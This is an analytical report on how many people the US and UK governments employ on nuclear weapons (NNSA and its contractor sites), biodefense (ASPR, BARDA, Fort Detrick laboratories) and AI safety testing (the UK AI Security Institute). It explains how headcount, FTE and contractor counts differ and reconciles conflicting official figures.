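# How many people governments employ on nuclear weapons, biodefense and AI safety, and what the numbers imply

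## What is being compared, and who counts as part of a government workforce?

Governments employ people to build and maintain nuclear weapons, to prepare for epidemics and biological attacks, and, since 2023, to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. All of this work concerns rare events that could kill very large numbers of people, so a reader might want to compare the workforces and ask whether their sizes make sense.

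The best-known figures are for one agency in each field. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear warheads, nonproliferation and naval reactors, has about 60,000 people at its laboratories, plants and sites, according to the department's annual budget request, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, is budgeted for 950 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best known of the government bodies that test AI, reported "100+ technical staff" on its website in June 2026.

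At face value, there are about 63 nuclear workers for every person at ASPR and 600 for every technical employee at UK AISI, but the figures don't measure the same thing. Private companies employ most of the 60,000 nuclear workers. ASPR's 950 measures working time, not strictly the number of people. UK AISI's 100 leaves out some of the institute's staff, and it comes from a different country than the other two figures.

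### What the organisations do

NNSA is largely an industrial operation. Its staff and contractors maintain the existing US warheads, dismantle retired ones, and make new components out of plutonium, enriched uranium and lithium. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Department of Energy says it is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and aims to produce 80 plutonium pits (the cores of a warhead's first stage) a year as close to 2030 as possible. Congress gave NNSA's weapons work $20.4 billion for 2026.

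ASPR prepares the country for all kinds of health emergencies, including hurricanes, and manages the federal stockpile of emergency medicines. Its work on biological threats centres on the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Hardly anyone buys an anthrax treatment in an ordinary year, so BARDA supports the costly late stages of development and then buys the products through a fund called Project BioShield. ASPR reports that by January 2026, BARDA funding had supported 109 approvals, licences and clearances by the US drug regulator.

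An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. UK AISI tests leading models before and after companies release them, studies questions such as how far a model can help with a cyberattack and how well its safeguards hold up, and briefs ministers and allied governments on the results. Its budget is £66 million a year. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they build more powerful systems and calls for regulation grow louder. Its place in Whitehall has recently shifted. The science department that housed it was disbanded in July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House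 of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*), and the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### Employing, contracting and buying

A state can hire people to do work directly. UK AISI is the clearest case here, since the researchers who test the models work for the government. But it also gives more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, who are not among its technical staff.

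At the nuclear laboratories, the government owns the site, and a company or consortium, called a management and operating contractor, runs it and employs the workforce. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Management and Operating Contracts* (2026), part of the rules for US federal purchasing, such a contract covers a government-owned or government-controlled establishment devoted wholly or mainly to a major programme of the agency. The contractor may not supervise government personnel or decide basic policy, but in most other respects its workers resemble a permanent public workforce. Their work is substantially separate from the company's other business, and the rules call for special protection of staff and work when one contractor replaces another. According to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal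 agencies for Congress, about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 of these contractor employees in May 2024, a ratio of roughly one to 30.

BARDA instead buys what it needs from companies. The scientists who develop a smallpox vaccine and the technicians who fill the vials work for a pharmaceutical company, usually in its own buildings, and no government workforce figure includes them. A fairly small group of public employees chooses projects, writes contracts and supervises them. In fiscal year 2026 BARDA has 268 full-time equivalents and a budget of $1.05 billion, while Project BioShield has another $850 million and no staff of its own. Together, the two budgets amount to about $7 million per BARDA full-time equivalent. Across ASPR, pay and benefits account for about $212 million out of $3.69 billion, or less than 6 percent.

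The choice between these arrangements greatly changes the count of nuclear workers. If the US government employed its weapons workers directly, as Britain employs its AI testers, NNSA's federal staff would rise from 1,800 to nearly 57,000, even though no more people would be doing the work. If it instead bought finished components from private factories, as BARDA buys vaccines, the federal count would stay at about 1,800, and the other 55,000 workers would disappear from the published figures while doing the same jobs. The nuclear effort therefore looks about twice the size of ASPR when only federal employees are counted, and about 60 times the size when contractors are included.

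### One organisation, four correct sizes

The counting units make a difference too, although a smaller one. Headcount is the number of people employed on a given date, whatever hours they work. US statisticians call it "on-board" employment. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers who add up to that. The exact rule is in OMB's *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), the instructions that the White House budget office gives to agencies:

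FTE = regular hours worked in the fiscal year ÷ compensable hours in that year

FTEs for 2026 are total hours worked divided by 2,088, the number of hours in 261 eight-hour days. The total includes paid leave but not overtime. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* (2023) notes that an agency with 10 FTEs may have 20 employees, all working half-time. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau planned to hire 500,000 enumerators, many of them likely part-time. They would increase a headcount taken that season far more than the year's FTEs.

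Technical staff are researchers, engineers and scientists, not people in policy, operations and support. The category has no formula like the one for an FTE, so an organisation has some freedom in deciding whom to count. Contractor staff work for a company that the government pays. Even when they work alongside federal employees, they don't meet the OMB definition of one, which requires an official appointment and supervision by a federal officer.

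A hypothetical institute employs 80 people full time and 40 half time all year. Sixty of these 120 employees are researchers or engineers. A company supplies another 30 people, who work there full time. A report could correctly give the institute's size as 120 employees, 100 full-time equivalent employees, 60 research and engineering employees, or 150 people including contractors.

| What one counts | Size of the invented institute | Where the same kind of count appears |
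|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 60 | UK AISI's "100+" |
| Full-time equivalents | 100 | ASPR's 950 |
| Headcount of employees | 120 | US federal payroll statistics |
| Everyone at work there, contractors included | 150 | NNSA's 60,000 |

An identical rival institute could appear two and a half times as big if it published only its largest number. Real figures can also mix units. ASPR's total of 950 adds 838 civilians to 112 uniformed personnel, who are measured in a different unit. OMB rules count uniformed personnel by "average strength" over the year, on the ground that they are always full-time.

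### The workers whom payroll statistics leave out

Throughout the US government, the people on the payroll are not the only ones who do the work. Paul Light, the scholar who did most to measure this difference, argued in the Volcker Alliance's *The True Size of Government* (2017) that the US has a "blended workforce" of federal employees, contract workers and people whose jobs depend on federal grants. He added that politicians who promise to shrink the government talk only about the employees.

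No register of the other two groups exists, so Light had to estimate them from spending. Each federal purchase carries an industry code that shows what kind of thing the government bought. Light's analysts fed the amounts into a model of the US economy that converts spending in an industry into jobs, both at the firm that holds the contract and at its suppliers. They left out jobs supported by these workers' own spending, such as selling sandwiches near a shipyard, because those are not government jobs in any useful sense. The result is an estimate of how many jobs a given sum would normally support, not a count of actual people.

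By this method, there were 2.3 contract and grant workers for every federal employee in 2002. The ratio rose to 3.0 in 2005, with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to 3.4 in 2010, after the economic stimulus, before falling again. Federal employment hardly changed. In *The true size of government is nearing a record high* (Brookings, 2020), Light attributed this stability to a limit of 2 million permanent employees that Congressman Jamie Whitten devised in 1950. Congress repealed the limit in the 1960s, but presidents and legislators kept treating 2 million as a natural ceiling, and gave the work that no longer fitted under it to contractors and grantees. Light put the full 2020 workforce at 367,000 for the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, and 828,000 for the health department, which includes ASPR. These estimates show that the number of people on the payroll is a poor guide to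 the full workforce, but they cover everything the two departments do, so we can't use them to work out how many contract and grant workers support ASPR's 950 employees.

The latest estimate of this kind, from the Atlanta Fed's *Impact on labor market of potential reductions in federal employment* (2025), is about 8.3 million FTEs in February 2025, excluding active-duty military, postal workers and temporary census staff. It assumes that Light's 2017 ratio of 2.6 contract and grant workers per federal employee still held, because nobody had produced the underlying data since. But Light's own ratio for 2020 was about 3.1, which would make 8.3 million too low.

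Federal headcount fell by 10.3 percent during 2025, to 2,074,649 in December, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). Applying the 2017 ratio to that payroll would give a total of about 7.5 million, and the 2020 ratio would give about 8.5 million. The current total is very uncertain, because these estimates differ by a million and it is unknown whether contract and grant jobs fell in step with the payroll.

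Most agencies do not know how many contractors they have. When GAO asked 23 agencies about their cybersecurity workers, most could not state the size of that workforce, and FedScoop reported that 22 of the 23 had partial data or none on the contractors. The Defense Department does somewhat better. Companies that sell it services must report their hours of direct labour, and officials use those hours to estimate contractor FTEs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. But in Brookings' *Is government too big*, from 2025, the political scientist Elaine Kamarck still judged the contractor workforce impossible to measure precisely, and mentioned a government office where only the colour of the badge separates contractors from civil servants. NNSA is unusual because its contractors work at a handful of known sites, so it can include them in its headline figure. Their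 inclusion is a large part of why the figure looks so big.

### What people want a headcount to tell them

People compare headcounts because they hope to learn something else from them, and it is not always the same thing.

Headcount is weak evidence of a government's priorities, though people often compare it for that purpose. Even a government that employs 600 times as many people on one danger as on another may not care more about the first. Project BioShield has $850 million and no staff, so by headcount it would have no priority at all. The nuclear weapons staff is 63 times the size of ASPR's, but the 2026 weapons budget is only about five and a half times as large. Staffing also depends on the kind of work. A plutonium plant needs machinists, guards and maintenance crews whatever priority a president gives nuclear weapons, and a team that tests software needs none of them.

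Others read the headcount as a measure of capacity, meaning what the state can get done. This reading is stronger, provided that one compares an agency's staff with their own workload rather than with another agency's staff. GAO made this comparison for NNSA's federal employees and found that planned budget requests through fiscal year 2026 remained about 200 positions below the level that NNSA's own 2020 study had identified as necessary, which left too few people to manage the work. But capacity also includes contractors, equipment and access to information. UK AISI has priority use of public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and AI companies let it examine models before release. A team of the same size without that computing power and access could do much less.

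The remaining inference is about where another person would help most. The usual argument, from neglectedness, is that if very few people work on a problem, the easiest and most useful tasks are probably still undone, so a newcomer will achieve more there than as the 60,001st worker in a crowded field. That may well be right for AI safety, but the headcount alone is not enough to show it, because the newcomer's effect also depends on what they would do and whether the organisation could use them. A crowded field can also be short of people in the roles that hold up the rest of the work. NNSA's missing 200 are a third of one percent of the workforce of 60,000, but equal to 11 percent of the 1,800 federal staff who supervise everyone else.

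## How many people work in the US nuclear weapons complex, and on what?

About 60,000 people, most of them at eight sites, work for the companies that run the US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. The federal staff who supervise them number 1,846 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2026. The Defense Department develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), so these figures exclude missile crews and submariners.

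The 60,000 figure comes from the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027. A year earlier, NNSA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* put the number at 65,500. Losing 5,500 people in one year would sharply reverse the workforce's rapid growth since 2010, but the difference may only reflect a change in whom NNSA counts.

### The missing 5,500

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina may explain the drop. Contractors there extract tritium, a radioactive gas that has to be replenished regularly in warheads because it decays quickly. The department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up waste from Cold War production, used to manage the site's contract. NNSA has since taken it over, and according to the fiscal 2026 request the transfer added 13,000 people. If the 65,500 included clean-up workers whom NNSA later left out of its count, the total would have fallen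 even if no one lost a job.

It is unclear whether the 65,500 includes the 13,000. The contractors already had about 60,000 employees in September 2023, including some at Savannah River, so another 13,000 would have brought the total to about 73,000. Unless thousands of people left other sites, either the 65,500 omits many of the 13,000 or NNSA had already counted many of them in the 60,000.

NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists two different totals, 62,842 and 62,472, on consecutive pages for federal and contractor employees on 30 September 2023. The lower total is almost certainly right. It equals the total from a year earlier, 57,498, plus the net increases NNSA reported of 4,940 contractor employees and 34 federal ones. NNSA also reported that 11,728 employees, or 18.8 percent of the workforce, could retire, and that percentage matches only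 the lower total. That total includes 60,017 contractor employees.

A real fall of 5,500 is possible but hard to reconcile with the usual rate of departures. In fiscal 2023, 2,950 contractor employees left their jobs, including people who moved from one site to another. Another 1,170 reached the end of temporary jobs on the Uranium Processing Facility, a large construction project in Tennessee. To shrink by 5,500 in a year, the contractors would have had to lose about a third more people than these two groups combined and replace none of them. Congress was also raising the weapons budget at the time. Sandia National Laboratories laid off about 400 people, far too few to explain the difference, though the end of more temporary construction jobs could explain some of it.

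The lower number seems to be the current one, since GAO put the contractor workforce at the eight sites at about 59,000 in July 2026. A change in how workers were counted seems more likely than a mass departure, but the published figures do not show which occurred.

Either total is high by recent standards. The workforce, including federal employees, grew by 46 percent in five years, from 42,690 in fiscal 2018 to 62,472 in fiscal 2023. It is still much smaller than at the end of the 1980s, when more than 115,000 people worked at 14 facilities, according to a government estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Some of those facilities made plutonium and enriched uranium for new weapons, which the US stopped doing after the Cold War, so the two workforces were not doing the same work.

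The official count also leaves out many people who work on the weapons programme. The Department of Energy (2023), in its stockpile plan for fiscal 2024, excluded construction crews, suppliers, and the temporary and support staff whom the sites and federal offices hire through other companies. For the plutonium plant under construction at Savannah River alone, one labour agreement gives the contractor access to more than 2,500 skilled tradespeople. Nobody has published a total for these excluded groups, so 60,000 is best read as the number of people on the main contractors' payrolls.

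### The federal staff

NNSA's main salary account and a small shared departmental fund paid for 1,967 FTEs in fiscal 2025 and 1,846 in fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Energy. The request for fiscal 2027 is 1,992, which is 25 more than in fiscal 2025. Ten of the 146 FTEs that would be added in fiscal 2027 come from the shared fund, which pays for staff at US diplomatic missions. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees after earlier staff losses (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*).

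These totals exclude two groups of federal employees, who are paid from separate accounts. One is the staff of Naval Reactors, the NNSA office responsible for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. The other is the secure transport workforce, the armed agents and pilots who move warheads and nuclear material between sites.

The transport workforce probably numbers about 600, based on two rough calculations. First, the stockpile plans imply a federal headcount of about 2,455 in September 2023, excluding Naval Reactors but apparently including the transport staff. GAO put the federal workforce at about 1,800 in May 2024, some 650 fewer. Second, the department has requested $144 million for the transport staff's pay, travel and expenses in fiscal 2027. That would cover at most about 580 FTEs at the average cost of other NNSA federal employees, which is $246,000 each in pay and benefits.

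Most of the 1,846 work in headquarters offices. Only 539 belong to the eight field offices that watch over the contractors on site.

### The eight sites

Three of the sites are laboratories that design weapons and do related research, and four are production plants. The last is the Nevada National Security Site, where scientists compress plutonium with explosives underground without setting off a nuclear chain reaction. The amounts in the table cover all NNSA spending at each site, including construction and non-weapons work.

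| Site | Main weapons work | NNSA funding, fiscal 2026 | Federal field office FTEs, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Warhead design, plutonium pits | $4.71 billion | 73 |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Design of non-nuclear parts, fitting the weapon together | $3.00 billion | 82 |
| Livermore, California | Warhead design, fusion experiments | $2.55 billion | 64 |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Uranium and lithium components | $2.42 billion | 74 |
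| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium, future pit production | $1.84 billion | 67 |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | $1.59 billion | 46 |
| Pantex, Texas | Warhead assembly and dismantlement, high explosives | $1.18 billion | 71 |
| Nevada | Underground experiments | $0.79 billion | 62 |

A site's spending is a poor guide to how many people work there, because a large building project can add billions of dollars for concrete and equipment. The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 will cost an estimated $10.35 billion.

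The last detailed breakdown of staff is for 30 September 2022, when the contractors had 55,077 employees. Of these, 36,125 worked at the three laboratories and the Nevada site, and 18,952 at the four production plants, according to the Department of Energy. So about two-thirds of the workforce was at sites that mainly do research, design and testing. The laboratories also do some manufacturing. Los Alamos makes plutonium pits, and Sandia makes neutron generators, which help to start the nuclear reaction.

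Los Alamos had 11,275 employees in fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2025, the laboratory reported 16,487 regular employees and 1,378 contractors, although its published total does not match the sum of the two. The 2022 and 2025 employee counts may well cover different groups of people, so the 46 percent increase between them may not all be growth. The 2022 count seems to have left out 647 postdoctoral researchers and nearly 2,100 students, and the plan that year was to add only about 1,000 full-time equivalents over the next few years.

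Los Alamos has changed whom it counts before. In fiscal 2022 it began to include 423 guards and 242 limited-term employees, 665 people in all. It reported growth of 8.2 percent that year, or about 855 people. If the laboratory did not revise the previous year's figure to match, more than three-quarters of this growth came from the new definition. Similar changes at a few sites could account for much of the gap between 65,500 and 60,000.

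Sandia had 16,915 employees in fiscal 2024, before its layoffs. This official headcount includes people who don't work on nuclear weapons, because Sandia also does research for other federal agencies and for customers outside the government, and has separate programmes on energy and homeland security.

### Scientists, machinists and guards

To compare this workforce with the technical staff of an AI safety institute, we need to know what jobs these workers do. In September 2022, engineers were the largest occupational group among contractor employees, followed by professional administrators, general managers and scientists, according to the Department of Energy. Technicians, machine operators and craft workers such as welders and electricians together made up nearly a quarter of these employees. The complex also has more than 2,200 guards, who protect over 6,000 buildings, according to the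 department's latest budget request.

This ranking limits how many scientists and engineers there can be. Scientists outnumber each of the three hands-on groups (technicians, operators and craft workers), which together make up a quarter of the workforce. Scientists must therefore be at least a third of that quarter, or about 8 percent of the workforce. If managers and administrators were also at 8 percent each and the smaller categories were negligible, engineers would make up half of the workforce, and engineers and scientists together would number about 35,000 out of 60,000. If all the categories outside the hands-on jobs were instead about the same size, engineers and scientists together would number only about 13,000.

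A reasonable estimate between these extremes is 20,000. Guards are just under 4 percent of the workforce. Without them and the hands-on jobs, a little over 70 percent remains, mostly engineers, scientists, managers and administrators. Engineers are the largest of these four groups and scientists the smallest, so together they probably make up about half of that 70 percent. That is 35 percent of the workforce, or about 21,000 people, and slightly fewer after allowing for the clerical staff also included in the 70 percent.

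Some of these 20,000 do work with no real counterpart at an AI institute, such as the engineers who keep the furnaces running at Y-12. If scientists and engineers were spread evenly across the complex, about 13,000 of them would work at the laboratories and the Nevada site. The share is almost certainly higher at research sites, which need more scientists and engineers than factories do. The number of people comparable to an AI institute's technical staff is therefore probably between 13,000 and 20,000, but this estimate could be off by several thousand in either direction.

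Job titles add to the uncertainty. At Los Alamos, the number of general managers rose by 18.5 percent in fiscal 2022 because the laboratory reclassified technical managers in its pit production areas. Such changes can remove people with scientific training from the technical categories. The counts may also leave out postdoctoral researchers. The complex had 1,550 of them in fiscal 2022, and at least at Los Alamos, the official headcount appears to exclude them.

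NNSA has struggled to work out how many scientists and engineers it needs. For a 20-year research plan, it asked its contractors what additional staff they would require. Their estimates came to $1.2 billion a year, far more than NNSA had expected. GAO found that the laboratories had understood the question differently, and some had counted staff as part of programme costs. NNSA officials considered the data unreliable and left workforce costs out of the plan, which they finished in July 2024. Two years later, GAO recommended that NNSA complete the analysis, and NNSA has outlined how it intends to.

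The headcount also doesn't distinguish trainees from veteran designers. In September 2023, 33,412 employees, more than half of the workforce, had spent less than five years at their current site, according to NNSA. Many had worked elsewhere before, but experience in another industry doesn't fully prepare them for this work. In some programmes, a new employee needs three years to get a security clearance, pass the reliability checks for work with nuclear material and reach a basic level of competence. So at any time, part of the workforce is learning the job or teaching it to someone else.

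### Weapons work and everything else

NNSA also tries to keep other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, prepares for nuclear emergencies and supplies the Navy with reactors. It budgets much less for these tasks than for the weapons programme.

| NNSA activity | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion |
| Nonproliferation programmes | $1.88 billion | $1.69 billion |
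| Counterterrorism and incident response | $0.53 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Naval reactors | $2.13 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Federal salaries and expenses | $0.53 billion | $0.58 billion |
| Total | $25.40 billion | $32.80 billion |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding, some small pension payments and leftover money from earlier years. Weapons account for 80 percent of the 2026 total. All of the $3.89 billion that Congress gave NNSA in a separate tax and spending law also goes to weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

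Research is a fairly small part of the weapons budget. In fiscal 2026, the programme for research, technology and engineering gets $3.3 billion, or 16 percent. Maintaining and updating the warheads gets $5.9 billion, modernising the production plants gets $5.3 billion, and running and repairing the sites gets $3.3 billion. Physical security costs $1.2 billion, more than twice the budget for counterterrorism and incident response.

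The 60,000 figure appears to include few or no naval reactor workers. The 2022 count excluded them, and the two main naval reactor laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, are not among the eight sites. The two laboratories together receive about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Their staff design propulsion plants rather than weapons, but including them would raise the nuclear total.

The Department of Energy does not divide the 60,000 between weapons and nonproliferation, and many laboratory employees work on both. Dividing them in proportion to the two accounts' 2026 budgets gives a rough estimate of 54,000 people on weapons and 6,000 on nonproliferation, counterterrorism and emergency response.

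But much of the nonproliferation money goes to places other than the eight sites. In fiscal 2027, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state would get $239 million of it and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee $211 million. The eight sites would receive $1.33 billion of the $2.39 billion in the nonproliferation account, against $22.5 billion from the weapons account. Nonproliferation would be less than 6 percent of their funding from the two accounts, and the same share of their workforce would be about 3,300 people. This is probably too low, because much of the weapons money pays for construction and equipment instead of staff. A range of 3,000 to 6,000 people seems fair for the eight sites. Others do similar work at laboratories outside the count.

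Some of these employees help other countries give up highly enriched uranium or guard it better, and others develop sensors that can detect a secret nuclear test. The 2027 request would cut funding by 26 percent for the programme that secures nuclear and radioactive material abroad and stops smuggling, and by 19 percent for the one that removes or disposes of weapons-usable material. It would increase funding for counterterrorism and incident response by 29 percent. That funding supports the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, scientists and technicians who can deploy quickly to deal with a suspected nuclear device or a radiological accident.

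## How many people do governments employ on biodefense?

The US government employs about 470, 1,700 or 25,600 people on biodefense, depending on who is counted. The smallest figure covers the ASPR staff who get medical countermeasures developed, made and stored. The middle figure adds the rest of ASPR and the Army's main infectious disease laboratory. The largest includes everyone at several big institutions where only some people work on biodefense.

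None of these numbers is official. Nuclear weapons work happens mostly at eight sites under one agency, so the Department of Energy can publish a single total. Biodefense means protecting people against biological attacks, and in practice against natural epidemics too, because the same vaccines, tests and laboratories help with both. Several departments do this work, usually alongside their other work.

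### Who the 950 at ASPR are

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, ASPR divides its 950 FTEs for fiscal 2026 among nine programmes.

| Programme | FTEs, fiscal 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 268 | Development and purchase of medical countermeasures |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 181 | Storage and delivery of emergency medical supplies |
| National Disaster Medical System | 179 | Medical teams for disasters and major public events |
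| Operations | 124 | Central services |
| Preparedness and Emergency Operations | 88 | Emergency monitoring, plans and exercises |
| Policy and Planning | 37 | Strategy and requirements |
| Health Care Readiness and Recovery | 37 | Grants that prepare hospitals for emergencies |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 25 | US manufacture of essential medicines |
| Medical Reserve Corps | 11 | Support for a network of over 300,000 volunteers |

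BARDA and the stockpile together make up slightly less than half of the agency's staff, and both prepare for chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies as well as biological ones. The disaster medical staff mostly respond to events such as hurricanes and wildfires, but they also practise for outbreaks. In June 2025 they took part in an exercise that simulated moving patients with a dangerous infectious disease from Canada to the United States.

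The programme with "biodefense" in its name is one of the smallest, and much of its work concerns ordinary medicines. It has 25 FTEs and tries to bring the production of drugs and their ingredients back to the US. In 2024, after two hurricanes threatened the supply of intravenous fluids, it helped arrange 98 flights that brought in about 13.9 million units from abroad. ASPR wants to raise the programme's funds from $2.4 million to $327 million in fiscal 2027, mainly for a reserve of drug ingredients, but its estimate for salaries and expenses stays the same.

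ASPR's staff are unusually senior. Of the 818 positions on the main federal pay scale, 720 are in the top three of its 15 grades. This fits an agency whose employees mainly plan, buy and supervise. A laboratory or factory would need many more junior workers.

### Checking the 950

ASPR gives the same total of 950 for fiscal 2025, 2026 and 2027. An unchanged total would be surprising in any agency, and especially here, because ASPR proposes in its 2027 request to close the Medical Reserve Corps programme and pause hiring in the disaster medical system. The number of FTEs for disaster medicine nevertheless stays at 179.

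Shutdown plans provide a way to check ASPR's headcount, because each federal agency has to work out how many of its employees would keep working if funding lapsed. The ASPR plan that HHS, the health department, published in January 2026 would keep 663 people working, or 72 percent of the staff. It divides them into groups of 482 (53 percent of all staff) and 181 (20 percent). Only a total staff of 915 to 918 fits all three rounded percentages.

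The same calculation gives between 1,088 and 1,095 people for the plan that HHS published in December 2024, and between 1,075 and 1,086 for its fiscal 2024 plan. Headcount therefore fell by about 16 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, while the FTE figure in the budget stayed at 950. An annual FTE total need not match the headcount on any one day, but a fall this large should have lowered it at least slightly. ASPR seems to have carried the 950 forward as a planning figure rather than measured it again.

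Most of the remaining gap seems to involve uniformed staff. The budget includes 112 of them every year. ASPR had 113 officers of the Public Health Service, a uniformed federal health corps, in December 2024, but only 75 in January 2026. If the total of about 916 includes these 75, as the plan's wording suggests, ASPR had about 841 civilians, close to the 838 in the budget. The budget's civilian figure would then be current, but its uniformed figure would be more than a year old. Whatever explains the gap, 950 is only about 4 percent above the January 2026 total, which is close enough for comparisons with a workforce of 60,000.

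The headcount could be much larger if it included all the intermittent employees the disaster medical system relies on. These are typically doctors, nurses and other professionals who have regular jobs elsewhere and work for the government when it calls them up. ASPR deployed more than 1,250 personnel for emergencies, training and special events in fiscal 2025 through August, which is more than the total staff in the January shutdown plan. Either the plan leaves out most of the intermittent staff or many of them deployed more than once.

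### How BARDA gets products made

BARDA's 268 FTEs manage contracts with outside companies. The process begins when the Department of Homeland Security decides that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent poses a material threat to the country (there are currently 17 such threats). Health officials then work out what products the country would need against it. A company with a promising candidate can get BARDA money for late-stage development, which includes running large clinical trials, making the product reliably and applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. BARDA's staff also advise companies, and gave technical help to 80 manufacturers in fiscal 2025.

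Project BioShield can fund the last stages of a product's development before buying it, and ASPR describes the program's purchases as a market guarantee. BARDA prefers to find emergency uses for products that already have a commercial market, such as new antibiotics, because hospitals' purchases help keep them in production.

Purchased products go to the Strategic National Stockpile, or the company stores them for the government. The stockpile's 181 full-time-equivalent staff manage an inventory worth $11.9 billion, but commercial logistics firms provide much of the storage and handling. BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007. The budget document gives the number delivered or held by suppliers as 27 in one place and 34 in another.

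BARDA also runs the pandemic influenza programme, which, like BioShield, has no FTEs of its own. The programme pays vaccine manufacturers to keep their plants, egg supplies and ingredients ready. In fiscal 2025 these companies could make 660 million doses of vaccine antigen, the component that triggers immunity, within six months of receiving a new virus strain.

BARDA has recently begun to hand some of the search for new products to partners. Its five "accelerator" hubs, each for one field of technology, dealt with more than 1,000 start-ups in 2025 and supported over 60 companies. One hub, VITAL, helps run a prize competition for antivirals that work against whole families of viruses. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) lists nine winners that will receive $2.5 million each, including Stanford University, Rockefeller University and the drug company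 Shionogi. BARDA also raised the competition's total funding from $100 million to $150 million. In the next stage, teams will earn money by reaching milestones.

BARDA had supported 109 approvals, licences and clearances by January 2026, which is good evidence that the model can produce results. The total includes diagnostic tests and new uses and forms of existing products, so fewer than 109 are new drugs. Recent examples include a freeze-dried version of the smallpox vaccine Jynneos and permission to use the burn treatment NexoBrid in children. BARDA's regular budget did not pay for everything, because some of the products received influenza funds or emergency money from Congress. The companies did the development work, and it is hard to know how many of the products they would have finished without BARDA.

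There is better evidence that the products are useful. Two vaccines and six treatments funded by BioShield have helped in the response to recent emergencies, including outbreaks of mpox and Ebola. But BARDA missed its fiscal 2025 target of making one more product eligible for emergency authorisation.

This way of working also leaves a small staff dependent on steady payments to suppliers. BARDA can use two-year funds to pay employees for up to five months of a government shutdown. But HHS warns that the country could lose the manufacturing capacity for entire product lines if there is too little money to renew contracts. BARDA would still have its 268 employees, but they would have much less work to supervise.

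### The military and Fort Detrick

The Defense Department places much of its biodefense work in the Chemical and Biological Defense Program. According to a job notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, the department's lead laboratory for medical biological defense is the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. USAMRIID's scientists study dangerous pathogens and work on vaccines, drugs and tests to protect troops.

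A USAMRIID web page archived in 2013 lists about 750 civilian, military and contractor employees, including about 200 scientists with doctorates. The rest included technicians, veterinarians, security staff and building maintenance staff. The figure is 13 years old, so the present number could easily differ by a hundred or more. But it covers only biological work and, like the nuclear figure, includes contractors.

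The staff of the programme's other main parts are harder to count. A joint acquisition office buys protective equipment, detectors, vaccines and drugs for all the armed services. The Army's Chemical Biological Center develops detectors and protective gear. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency manages some of the research, but it also works to deter strategic attacks of all kinds (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Battle Rattle*, 2025), so most of its staff may not work on pathogens.

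None of the three appears to publish a current count of its biological defence staff. A combined chemical and biological headcount would include people who test gas masks against nerve agents, and there is no obvious way to subtract them. Many employees work on both chemical and biological defence. A protective suit, for example, has to keep out chemical droplets as well as particles that carry a virus.

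The Department of Homeland Security has its own laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which studies biological threats and analyses evidence from suspected attacks. This report has no separate staff figure for NBACC either, but the laboratory is at Fort Detrick, as is a high-security laboratory belonging to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The whole post has about 11,000 military, federal and contractor employees, according to its 2024–2025 welcome guide, and that number is an upper limit for all of these laboratories together.

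Most of these 11,000 people probably do not work on biodefense. The post's tenants come from five cabinet departments, and their work also includes global telecommunications and managing medical supplies. USAMRIID's 750 would be about 7 percent of the total. The Chemical Biological Center is elsewhere in Maryland, so the 11,000 do not include its main workforce.

### CDC and NIH

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would investigate a suspicious outbreak whatever its origin, and its laboratories and epidemiologists are essential to the country's defences. But CDC employees also work on smoking, injuries and chronic disease, so counting all of them as biodefense staff would overstate the total.

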